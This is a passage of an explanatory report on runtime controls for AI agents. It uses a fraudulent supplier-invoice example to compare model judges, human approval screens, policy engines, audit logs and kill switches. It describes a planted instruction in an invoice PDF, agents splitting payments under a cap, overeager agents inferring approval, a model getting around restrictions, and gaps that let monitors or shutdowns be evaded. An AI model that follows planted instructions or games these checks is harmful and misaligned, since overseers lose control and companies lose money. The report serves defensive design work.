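Delegation makes the comparison harder. When an agent gives part of its task to a second agent, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction at handover, while it still has the user's message. When the second agent finishes, the judge reviews all its actions, but by then it can only add a warning to the results.

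Counting blocks is a cruder way to notice that a session has gone wrong. Auto-review stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Auto mode's limit of twenty blocks covers the whole session, so false alarms alone could reach it in a very long run. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, that would take about 5,000 harmless calls. Neither limit helps if the judge approves every step, as it might with the old Hallam balance.

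Other monitors assess whole sessions. OpenAI added one after its long-running model got around restrictions, and Apollo has tested language models that rate entire coding sessions for severity on a scale from 1 to 10. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built test sets of complete agent runs, including runs in Codex, and classified each risk by its source, how the agent failed, and the harm.

A reviewer can score well on whole runs while missing many harmful actions. In one of OpenAI's tests, Auto-review caught 96.1% of harmful runs, but a run counted as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it. If its misses were independent, a reviewer that missed half of all harmful actions would still catch 97% of runs that contained five of them. A run would also count as caught if the reviewer refused only the last action, after the harm was done.

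The timing of the check therefore matters. Apollo describes a choice between stepping in when an agent makes a risky change and waiting until the agent runs or publishes it. Stepping in early blocks more work that would have been harmless, while waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent harm. The company could review the whole session just before the agent submits a supplier payment, because most of what the agent has done until then is reversible.

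### Does a check have to be deterministic?

An auditor may ask six months later why the company's software allowed the Hallam payment. The auditor can rerun a coded rule on the same facts and get the same verdict, but a model judge may give a different one, so some engineers conclude that a company can't properly audit a model judge. Kaptein and colleagues require their policies to return the same score for the same inputs, and Anderson wanted a mechanism small enough to test completely, which rules out a language model.

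Auditors already review decisions that nobody can reproduce. A manager who approved a payment in March might have refused it on another day. The auditor looks at what she knew, what she decided and whether the evidence supports her decision. A model judge can leave a similar record. Google's software logs a verdict and a written reason for every call it evaluates, and a company could also keep the full input and the model version. The company could then rerun old cases to measure how often the verdict changes, which it can't do with the manager.

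The input and the verdict are better evidence than the written reason, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with what determined its verdict.

These arguments partly address different questions. Good logs let an auditor reconstruct a past decision whether or not the check is deterministic. But they can't assure the auditor that no unapproved payment above $1,000 will ever get through, so the company needs a coded rule for that. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and they don't expect systems of its kind to offer guarantees.

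Anthropic's newer "hard denies" are also subject to this limit. They stop auto mode from sending code or secrets outside even when the user asks it to, but only if the judge detects that an action would do so.

A deterministic check can also be consistently wrong. The cap on single transfers, for example, fails to stop the Hallam payment when the agent splits it into transfers below the cap. A sensible company would put the approval limit in code and use a model judge for what the code can't assess.

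### Should the judge read the agent's reasoning?

An agent's reasoning sometimes reveals a mistake that its actions don't. In the HANDBOOK.md test, Claude Opus 4.8 mixed up the approver in its written reasoning before it cleared the charge. A judge that had read this reasoning and the user profiles might have caught the error, but one that saw only the tool call would have had little reason to object.

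Anthropic leaves the agent's reasoning out of the judge's input because it might persuade the judge. If the agent has wrongly inferred that the user implicitly approved an action, its reasoning will include that claim, and the judge may accept it. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool results to the input, the judge did worse on overeager actions. The judge missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the tool calls, but without the user's messages it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

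OpenAI gives its reviewer the agent's visible messages and tool results but not the hidden reasoning. The two companies ran different tests, so their results don't show which approach is better.

They disagree less about whether anyone should read the model's reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that hides its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions. They recommend a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Anthropic also considers the two methods complementary. A judge of actions can catch an action that breaks a rule even if the model conceals its motive, while a monitor can catch signs of bad intent in the reasoning when the actions look innocent.

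Apollo notes that too little context prevents the blocking judge from making a sound decision, while too much adds cost and delay, exposes the judge to planted instructions and can make it less accurate. Anthropic's August changes suggest a partial solution. To strengthen the judge after Apollo's attacks, Anthropic mainly added facts about the surrounding systems, such as whether a code repository is public, rather than the agent's explanations.

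For the Hallam payment, the checkpoint could retrieve the account number on file and the list of open invoices from the finance system and pass them to the judge with the employee's message. These records would show that there are two invoices and that the account is new, without the judge having to read the attacker's PDF or the agent's description of it. A coded rule could also detect both facts, but the judge would still have to decide whether "Pay the Hallam invoice" covers a payment to an account that Hallam has never used.

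## Human approval of proposed actions

The employee can say which of two unpaid Hallam bills they meant, which neither a coded rule nor a model judge can determine. Asking a person is therefore the last resort, but it works only if that person notices what is wrong with the request. In the studies so far, people often failed to notice.

### What an approval step does

An approval step pauses the agent, shows someone the proposed action and waits for an answer. Kaptein and colleagues don't consider this a complete control, because somebody still has to decide when to ask, what to show the approver and what approval allows the agent to do.

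Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026 and found approval steps in 15. Some products require approval for every command. Others let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and require approval only before it acts outside the sandbox, or require approval only for commands that match a list of dangerous patterns.

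Most approval prompts show the raw command on a single line, which may reveal little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the file. The paper also analyses 290 user reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions through without a prompt, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

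The simplest approval covers one action, once. Many products also offer "always allow", which covers similar actions for the rest of the session or permanently. Each click adds to what the agent may do, and few products show users how much they have allowed. If a manager clicked "always allow" on the Hallam payment and the product stored only the tool's name, the agent could then pay anyone any amount. A payment approval should work only once and expire within hours.

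Some products also let the approver change an action before it runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that returns control to a person, who can alter the action's details. The manager could use this option to replace the account number from Hallam's PDF with the one on file.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

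Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which probably don't include the agent that pays Hallam. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As appropriate, the people who do it must be able to:

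- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar

None of this requires a person to approve each action. The article comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt. For other systems, an organisation might meet the requirement with monitoring and a stop button. Those would be poor protection for an agent that makes payments, because the money may be gone before anyone presses the button.

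The duty about automation bias is unusual because it concerns how an overseer thinks. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, finds that the duty is difficult to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The Act's article on this duty also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A company could train its approvers about automation bias, file the training records, and still have approvers who miss most of the dangerous requests.

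### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex. The two rates alone don't prove this, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Users' settings are stronger evidence, since 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

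Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (The command never ran.) Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier (its model judge). Its published totals are enough to fill in the whole table:

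| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person allowed** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6% of the 1,053 commands, and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). If either could stop a command, the two together would have blocked 943, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. Human review would have added so little because people blocked only 6 of the 116 commands (5%) that the classifier missed, compared with 137 of the 937 (15%) that it caught.

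The order of the checks matters even more. If the classifier referred flagged commands to a person instead of blocking them, and people answered as these testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 flagged commands. They would probably do better if they saw a warning and a reason for it, but a company shouldn't assume that adding a human decision after an automated block makes the system safer.

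Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they have seen so many. But testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses, and reducing the number of prompts would not be enough to prevent them.

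### How much weight the study can bear

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files of their own to lose and may have been less careful than usual. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful.

Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this study, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized the dangerous command's position. If it didn't, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers.

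The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems are unlikely to reverse it. The 13.6% figure may not apply to people guarding their own work, and it is weak evidence about a finance manager who reviews payments.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to share their data, and had a model rate the harm in each from 0 to 10. A 7 means damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

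These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people who keep manual approval may do so because they work on systems where mistakes have serious consequences. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer.

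### Independent studies of approvers

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of emails and travel. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the user's requests.

People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, so seeing fewer prompts didn't noticeably help. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they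 saw.

Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but few people would mind it. A user who says yes to travel insurance has arguably authorised it by doing so. A manager who approves a supplier payment has less freedom, because she is applying the company's rule and spending its money.

Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. They read plain descriptions instead of shell commands, supervising was their only task, and more than a third of the actions were inappropriate. Anthropic's testers had coding work to do and saw only one bad command per session. A finance manager with a full inbox, who sees a fraudulent invoice perhaps twice a year, is more like Anthropic's testers in these respects.

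Developers' own accounts suggest that the attention they give approval requests varies a lot. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Respondents may have overstated how carefully they read.

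Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects with no visible sign of failure. They often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Giving people more to read doesn't necessarily help them find errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people missed errors in long lists of an agent's actions, and warns that summaries of those lists can hide errors.

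### Who assembles the evidence

In Joseph's procurement case, even a careful reviewer could not have learned about the lawsuit and the failed audit from the screen, because the agent left them out. An agent can omit such facts without intending to deceive, and an attacker can also exploit its summaries. The Singapore Consensus notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks that present reviewers with harmless-looking summaries.

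Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the approval screen matters in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

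They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
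| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organising the facts better seems to have helped further, but the uncertainty range for that extra gain includes zero. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the organised version. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half the requests were unsafe.

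The facts on the best screen came from a recorder that logs the agent's actual tool calls and tracks which files each new file came from. The recorder never uses the agent's own account of its actions. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues on 120 violating actions, the software raised an alert for 107, reported that it lacked the evidence to judge 6, and missed 7. A missed violation would not appear on the approver's screen, so the approver would miss it too.

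### Two screens for the Hallam payment

A typical approval prompt for the Hallam payment might look like this:

```
The accounts-payable agent wants to use: submit_payment

"Paying Hallam's outstanding invoice for $5,000, due Friday."

[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Deny]
```

The agent wrote the sentence in quotation marks. Everything in it may be true, but the manager can't see that there are two bills or that the account is new. A better screen would take its facts from the company's own systems:

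```
PAY $5,000.00 TO HALLAM

This payment would go to an account Hallam has never used.

Employee's request   "Pay the Hallam invoice"        [request log]
Why you are asked    Payment is above $1,000         [payment policy]
Account to be paid   Ends 8830, from an emailed PDF  [tool log]
Account on file      Ends 2217, paid 14 times        [supplier record]
Open invoices        1182 and 1190, $5,000 each      [finance system]
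This payment is for  1190                            [tool call]
Call to Hallam       NONE RECORDED                   [supplier record]

The approval covers invoice 1190, this account and this amount. It can be used once and expires at 5 pm today. The company may not be able to recover the money.

[Approve once]   [Ask the employee]   [Reject]
```

The most important fact is at the top, and each line names its source so the manager can open the original. The missing phone call is marked as missing instead of being left blank. "Ask the employee" lets the manager find out which bill was due instead of guessing.

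To build this screen, someone has to list the facts that each kind of decision needs and the system that holds each one. For Joseph's procurement case, the list could include the latest audit result from the quality department and open lawsuits from the legal department. Ordinary code would fetch them every time, whether or not the agent mentioned them. The list would still omit whatever its author didn't think of, such as a recent product recall, so the approver also needs a way to ask for more. The agent's explanation can go on the screen too, below the facts and labelled as the agent's own.

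### Deciding what to ask about

In Hossain and colleagues' study, the best approval screen took about twice as long to read as the plain prompt, so a company can use it for only a small share of actions.

Sending reviewers more requests can also reduce protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of reviewers whose attention runs down, though it did not test people. Anthropic's catch rates provide a rough example. Suppose an agent proposes 10 dangerous actions. If a reviewer sees all 10 among hundreds of routine requests and catches 5%, the company stops 0.5 of them on average. If the reviewer sees only the five worst, in a short list, and catches 17%, the company stops 0.85 on average. Both results are poor, and other checks have to handle the actions the reviewer never sees.

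The best candidates for human approval are actions that the company can't undo and that could do serious harm. Suppose its agents make 10,000 tool calls a day:

| Action | Calls a day | Can the company undo it? | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail, read records | 8,800 | There is nothing to undo | Coded rules |
| Edit drafts and internal notes | 1,000 | Yes, from saved versions | Coded rules, and a person who samples the results later |
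| Pay up to $1,000 to an account on file, email a known supplier | 150 | Sometimes | Coded rules with running totals, and a model judge |
| Pay more than $1,000 to an account on file | 40 | Often not | A manager |
| Pay a new account, change a supplier's bank details | 10 | Often not | A manager, after someone has phoned the supplier |

A change of bank details belongs in the last row because every payment made before the change is reversed may have gone to a fraudster, even though the software can restore the old number in a second.

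Reading plain prompts for all 10,000 calls would take about 45 hours a day, at 16.3 seconds each. If each manager could spend an hour a day on approvals, the company would need 45 managers, each handling about 220 requests. Under the table's rules, managers see 50 requests a day, which take 28 minutes at 33.2 seconds each. If the ten phone calls take ten minutes each, the total is a little over two hours, so two managers could share the work, with 25 requests and about an hour each. The times per request are medians from volunteers, and a manager who opens the source records will need longer.

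If business grows and the 40 large payments become 400, the managers will start to skim the requests. The company could then let coded rules release payments that match a purchase order and a delivery record, and have the managers review only the rest.

The timing of a request also affects its value. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents complete the whole task and leave the user to check the result. If the agent asks the employee about the two Hallam bills as soon as it finds them, the manager has one less thing to work out.

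A company can measure whether its approvers are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. The company could occasionally add a fake payment request with a changed account number, and have the checkpoint discard it whatever the manager decides. If a manager caught 16 of 20, her true catch rate would probably be between 58% and 92%. The paper also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing people who don't benefit from approval, which would rule out an employee whose supplier is chasing for the payment.

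## Combining the checks: order, ownership and records

The manager's approval covers one invoice, one account and one amount. To enforce it, the approval system, the policy engine and the payment system must describe the payment the same way. The company also has to decide what happens when one check allows the payment and another refuses it. Separate checks become one operating layer when they share a description of each action, an order of evaluation, a way to resolve conflicting results, a store of facts and a record.

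### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

In June 2026, Microsoft released the Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open format for connecting policies to agents, along with working code. Microsoft's customers had been scattering checks across their code, and a company that used three agent frameworks had to write the same rule three times. Policy engines for languages such as Rego and Cedar can evaluate a rule, but they didn't solve this problem because someone still has to decide when to call them, which facts to send and how to enforce the result.

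ACS puts those decisions in a file called a manifest. As Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* sets out, the manifest lists the policies, the points in an agent's run where they apply, the tools and their sensitivity labels, any classifiers or model judges to consult, and the system that handles approvals. There are eight points:

| Point | Possible check in the Hallam case |
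|---|---|
| Agent starts | The agent runs the approved version of its settings |
| User's request arrives | The employee may ask for payments |
| Before a model call | The input contains the company's rules |
| After a model call | The reply proposes no forbidden action |
| Before a tool call | The payment has approval and goes to an account on file |
| After a tool call | The invoice PDF contains no planted instructions |
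| Final answer | The agent's report matches what the bank did |
| Agent shuts down | The log is complete |

At each point, the harness sends ACS a snapshot of the relevant facts. ACS puts them in a standard form, adds the output of any classifier or judge, and passes everything to the policy engine. The harness then carries out one of the five verdicts in Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*: allow, warn, deny, escalate (send to a person) or transform (change the content, for example by removing an account number). The format is still in preview and may change. (A separate Agent Control Standard, which Pillar Security supports, has the same abbreviation.)

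The policy engine still handles the rules, and the harness handles all memory because ACS keeps no facts between calls. A running total for the Hallam invoice therefore works only if the harness stores the total and sends the current figure each time. If the harness reports a total of $0 before each of five transfers, ACS will allow all five.

ACS denies an action when something breaks, for example when a field that the manifest needs is missing. This doesn't protect a company from a permissive policy. The sample policy in Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* allows email by default and denies it only to addresses at one outside domain. An attacker who wanted Hallam's bank details could use an address at a different domain.

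### Which check runs first, and which verdict wins

It usually makes sense to run coded rules first, then the model judge, and to ask a person last. A payment that breaks a hard limit is then blocked within a few milliseconds, and nobody has to review it.

ACS partly reverses this order. It runs any judge listed for a point before the policy, which uses the judge's output as evidence. A coded ban can therefore overrule a judge that wrongly approves a payment, but even a payment the ban would stop has to wait for the judge. A company could avoid most of that delay by checking hard limits right after the model call, when the proposed payment is already visible, and running the judge only before the tool call.

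Each point has one policy, which must resolve conflicts between its rules. In Microsoft's tutorial, one rule denies email to the outside domain and another redacts tracking codes. An email that matches both produces two different verdicts, which Rego treats as an error. ACS should then deny the email, but the log would show an error instead of the real reason.

The toolkit's existing engine has explicit strategies for conflicts, which Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, defines. Suppose the finance department's rule permits approved payments by the accounts-payable agent, with priority 50. The security team's rule bans payments to unknown accounts across the company, with priority 10. A manager has approved a payment to an unknown account:

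| Strategy | Which rule wins | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | Any rule that denies | Deny |
| Allow overrides | Any rule that allows | Allow |
| Highest priority (the default) | Finance's rule | Allow |
| Most specific scope | Finance's rule, because it covers one agent | Allow |

Three of the four strategies release the money. For payments, the company should choose "deny overrides".

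The draft is also meant to stop teams from overriding company-wide bans, but the protection has gaps. A team can't replace a ban with a permission of the same name. But the rules, read literally, let the team add a permission under a new name with a higher priority, which would take effect because the engine stops at the first rule that matches. A team can also opt out of every company-wide rule with one setting. Under another clause, a denial from any source must block the action, which contradicts both. The draft is also inconsistent about what happens when an external engine crashes. One section requires a denial, while another applies the default, which is "allow" unless someone changes it. A company that uses the toolkit should test these cases before relying on it.

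### A governance layer for robots

ACS comes with no evidence about how well a combined layer works. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one for agents that control robots. The layer sits between the agent and the robot and has six parts: an admission check, a policy check, a monitor that watches the action while it runs, a recovery manager, human override and an audit log.

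Each robot skill's description lists the permissions it needs, its risk level, how to reverse it and the environments where it is allowed. If an agent asks to grasp an object near people, the policy check can allow the grasp with less force and at a lower speed. The monitor pauses the robot if someone walks into its path, and the recovery manager decides what happens next.

The researchers ran 1,000 simulated trials for each method and task. The layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions, exactly as many as two simpler designs that only check actions in advance. Its advantage came after the action had started. It recovered from 90.7% of failures, compared with 32.0% and 38.3% for the simpler designs. They also removed one part at a time:

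| Version | Unauthorised actions stopped | Violations detected during the action | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer | 97.2% | 58.5% | 93.0% |
| No admission check | 50.9% | 58.4% | 91.2% |
| No policy check | 56.7% | 61.1% | 92.2% |
| No monitor | 97.2% | 0% | 89.9% |
| No recovery manager | 97.2% | 57.8% | 31.1% |
| No human override | 79.3% | 60.5% | 91.6% |

When either the admission check or the policy check was removed, the layer stopped only just over half of the unauthorised actions, so the two checks evidently catch different violations.

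Most of the other numbers reflect how the researchers built the simulation. They gave the monitor a 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of detecting a violation, depending on the environment. These average 60%, and the main experiment measured a detection rate of 61.3%. Human approval was a random signal. The layer blocked no legitimate actions, which Qin and colleagues attribute partly to the simulation's clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions.

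In one result that applies directly to office agents, no action bypassed the checks, but the checks allowed 17 of 507 unauthorised actions.

### The Hallam payment from start to finish

This table follows the payment through the whole layer. In this version, Hallam has sent only invoice 1182, and invoice 1190 is a forgery. The delays are rough estimates.

| Step | Check and verdict | Delay |
|---|---|---|
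| The employee types "Pay the Hallam invoice" | Identity and permissions: allow | Milliseconds |
| The agent opens the newer PDF | Permissions: allow, and the harness labels the text untrusted | Milliseconds |
| The agent follows the planted line and tries to email the bank details | Rule on earlier reads: deny, because the address isn't in the supplier record | Milliseconds |
| The agent proposes $5,000 for invoice 1190, to the account in the PDF | Coded rule: deny, because the account isn't on file | Milliseconds |
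| The agent asks which bill is due, and the employee phones Hallam | The employee chooses 1182 | Minutes or hours |
| The agent proposes $5,000 for invoice 1182, to the account on file | Running total: within the invoice amount. Model judge: matches the request. Coded rule: escalate, because the payment is above $1,000 | Seconds |
| The manager reads the approval screen | Approve once | Half a minute to read, perhaps hours in a queue |
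| The checkpoint releases the payment | Payment system: allow, after confirming that the invoice is still unpaid | Under a second |
| The bank accepts the payment | Ordinary code sends Hallam a confirmation | None for the payment |
| The agent reports back | Final-answer check: allow, because the report matches the bank's response | Milliseconds |

The coded checks add little delay. A run with seven model calls and six tool calls reaches at most 30 ACS points, so at 50 milliseconds each, the checks add at most 1.5 seconds in total. A model judge adds more delay. The proxy in Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification Python SDK* may also cause a noticeable delay, because it holds back a streamed reply until it has checked the whole text.

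Nearly all the delay comes from waiting for people to respond. The software can suspend an action while it waits for approval, and the approval applies only to that action. If the company hasn't configured an approver, the software blocks the action. The harness handles resuming suspended actions, so the company's developers have to add the second check that the invoice is still unpaid.

### Who writes, tests and changes a rule

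The company could divide the work on the $1,000 rule like this:

| Task | Responsible | What they decide or do |
|---|---|---|
| Own the rule | Finance director | What counts as a payment, and who may approve one |
| Write the code | Engineer on the platform team | Which system supplies each fact |
| Test it | A second engineer, with cases from finance | Whether split payments and missing approvals get the right verdict |
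| Approve its release | Finance director and security team | Whether the test results are good enough |
| Change it | Anyone may propose a change, and the same two approve it | Whether the change needs a new dry run |

The agent should have no access to the rules, and neither should the employees whose payments the rules restrict. Urgent exceptions should expire automatically, because people tend to forget them. The toolkit's draft specification requires software to show the differences between two versions of a policy, which helps approvers see what they are approving.

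AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that a dry run can test a single new rule while the existing rules stay in force. AgentCore evaluates the new rule on every real request and counts how often it would have changed the decision. If the count stays at zero, enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. But the count would also be zero if the rule misspelled a tool name, so the company still needs test calls that the rule should block.

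AgentCore compares each new rule with the active rules, but not with other new ones. Suppose the company tests a permission for urgent payments and a ban on unknown accounts at the same time. The current rules already deny urgent payments to unknown accounts, so the ban appears to have no effect on them. Once the permission takes effect, the ban blocks payments that the dry run did not count. The company should release the two rules one at a time and repeat the dry run in between.

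After the dry run, the company could enforce the rule for one agent for a week, then for the others. If the rule blocks legitimate payments, AWS lets the company return it to log-only mode without deleting it. A separate setting stops the gateway from enforcing any rules. Whoever can change that setting can switch off the finance director's rule, so changing it should need the same approval as changing a rule.

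### A record that links policy to verdict

An auditor who asks why the agent paid Hallam needs to trace the payment back to a sentence in the company's policy. One record could hold everything:

```
Action           Pay $5,000.00, invoice 1182, account ending 2217
Agent and user   accounts-payable, for employee 311
Instruction      "Pay the Hallam invoice", then "1182"
Policy clause    Payments policy 4.2: manager approves above $1,000
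Coded rule       payment-approval, version 7
Facts used       Amount and account [finance system, 14:02]
Other checks     Running total: within limit
                 Model judge, version 3: matches request
First verdict    Escalate, 14:02
Approval         Manager 27, 14:40, this action only
Final verdict    Allow, 14:41
Result           Bank accepted, 14:41
Previous record  Hash of the record before this one
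```

Microsoft's policy engine draft only requires a record to include the policy, the rule, the verdict, the facts at the time and a timestamp. The company would have to add the written clause, the rule's version and the bank's response. ACS also leaves tool arguments out of its logs by default to protect confidential data. Those logs would show that a rule allowed a payment, but not which account received the money. The company should keep the full record in a separate store that few people can read.

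Agent Policy Specification, a smaller open project, requires the software to write the record before it releases or refuses an action. If the system then crashes, the company at least knows what the system was about to do. Because the record is written before the action, the bank's response has to go in a later entry.

The hash is a short code calculated from the contents of the previous record. If someone edits an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. But a person who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the company should regularly send the latest one to an outside party.

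Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires much less detail. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and the organisation using the system monitor it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. It doesn't require a record of which rule allowed an action. Even if the article applied to supplier payments, a company could probably comply and still be unable to answer the auditor's question about Hallam from its logs.

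### Stopping an agent and reversing its actions

Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), another draft, describes a kill switch for agents. Before stopping an agent, the switch tries to hand its unfinished steps to a substitute. This is useful if the agent has crashed. But if the company is stopping the agent because it is paying a fraudster, the substitute might finish the payment, so the company should cancel pending payments first.

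The switch can also fail. It sends a shutdown request to the agent's software and waits five seconds by default. If the agent hasn't stopped by then, the switch records that it is still running. The switch then removes the agent from its list either way, so on a literal reading a second press would have nothing to act on. The draft also defines a quarantine for misbehaving agents, but the reference code doesn't enforce it.

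IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), a work in progress, addresses the related problem that a log entry showing someone sent a stop order doesn't prove that the agent stopped. The order may pass through several systems before it reaches the software that has to enforce it, and that software may reject the order or fail to apply it. For Hallam, the most reliable method is to revoke the agent's credential in the payment system and confirm that a test payment fails.

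Microsoft has developers specify in advance whether each action can be undone fully, partly or not at all, which command undoes it, and how long that command remains available (at most 24 hours). If a step fails after its retries, the software undoes the completed steps in reverse order.

Some of those reversals are really new actions, such as sending Hallam a correction or asking the bank to return the money, and they may not work. Rollback was also the weakest part of recovery in the robot simulation, succeeding 53.3% of the time.

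### Inside or outside the agent platform

Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* argues that a company should govern agents from outside the products that build and run them. Companies will have agents from many vendors, and oversight has to keep working when one of those products behaves unpredictably. Forrester compares this to practices at JPMorgan, where a separate risk function validates models that product teams build, and at Airbnb, where independent guardrails stop experiments whose results drift too far.

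These comparisons support independent oversight more strongly than they support an outside check on every action. The risk function reviews a model, and Airbnb's guardrails react to overall results. Neither involves deciding within a second whether the employee meant invoice 1182. Forrester also concedes that existing control planes are largely embedded in individual vendors' products.

Salesforce builds control into the agent's definition. Its Agent Script language, open source since April 2026, lets a developer fix some decisions in code, such as the approval limit, and leave others to the model, such as the wording of the confirmation email. This is more precise than an outside check because the rule applies exactly where the decision is made. But it governs only agents written in Agent Script, and the developer who builds the agent may also write its limits.

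ACS falls between the two. A security team can write the policy outside the agent, but the harness still has to send accurate facts and enforce the verdict. Hard limits on money therefore still belong in systems that the agent's developers don't control.

A company has fewer choices when a vendor's agent exposes neither its plan nor its individual steps. The company can still control the agent's credentials and the systems the agent acts on, so the company's payment system can refuse a $5,000 transfer that lacks approval.

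If the agent runs on the company's own network, the company can also force its traffic through a gateway. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that needs no access to the model's internals. It sends every call to an outside service, database or file through one gateway, and it can cut a misbehaving agent off from the network. The paper reports no tests of the design. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the gateway receives only the calls that reach the company's systems.

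The company can recover some of the lost information by changing how it uses the agent. Employees could submit requests through the company's own page, which would give a model judge the original instruction. The vendor's agent could then return a proposed payment for the company's software to check and submit. These changes wouldn't help with work done entirely inside the vendor's systems, where the company has to rely on the contract and whatever logs the vendor provides.

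### The five tests against the checks

The table applies each check to Joseph's five cases. "Full" means a well-written rule would stop the case as he describes it, as long as every relevant action passes through the checkpoint.

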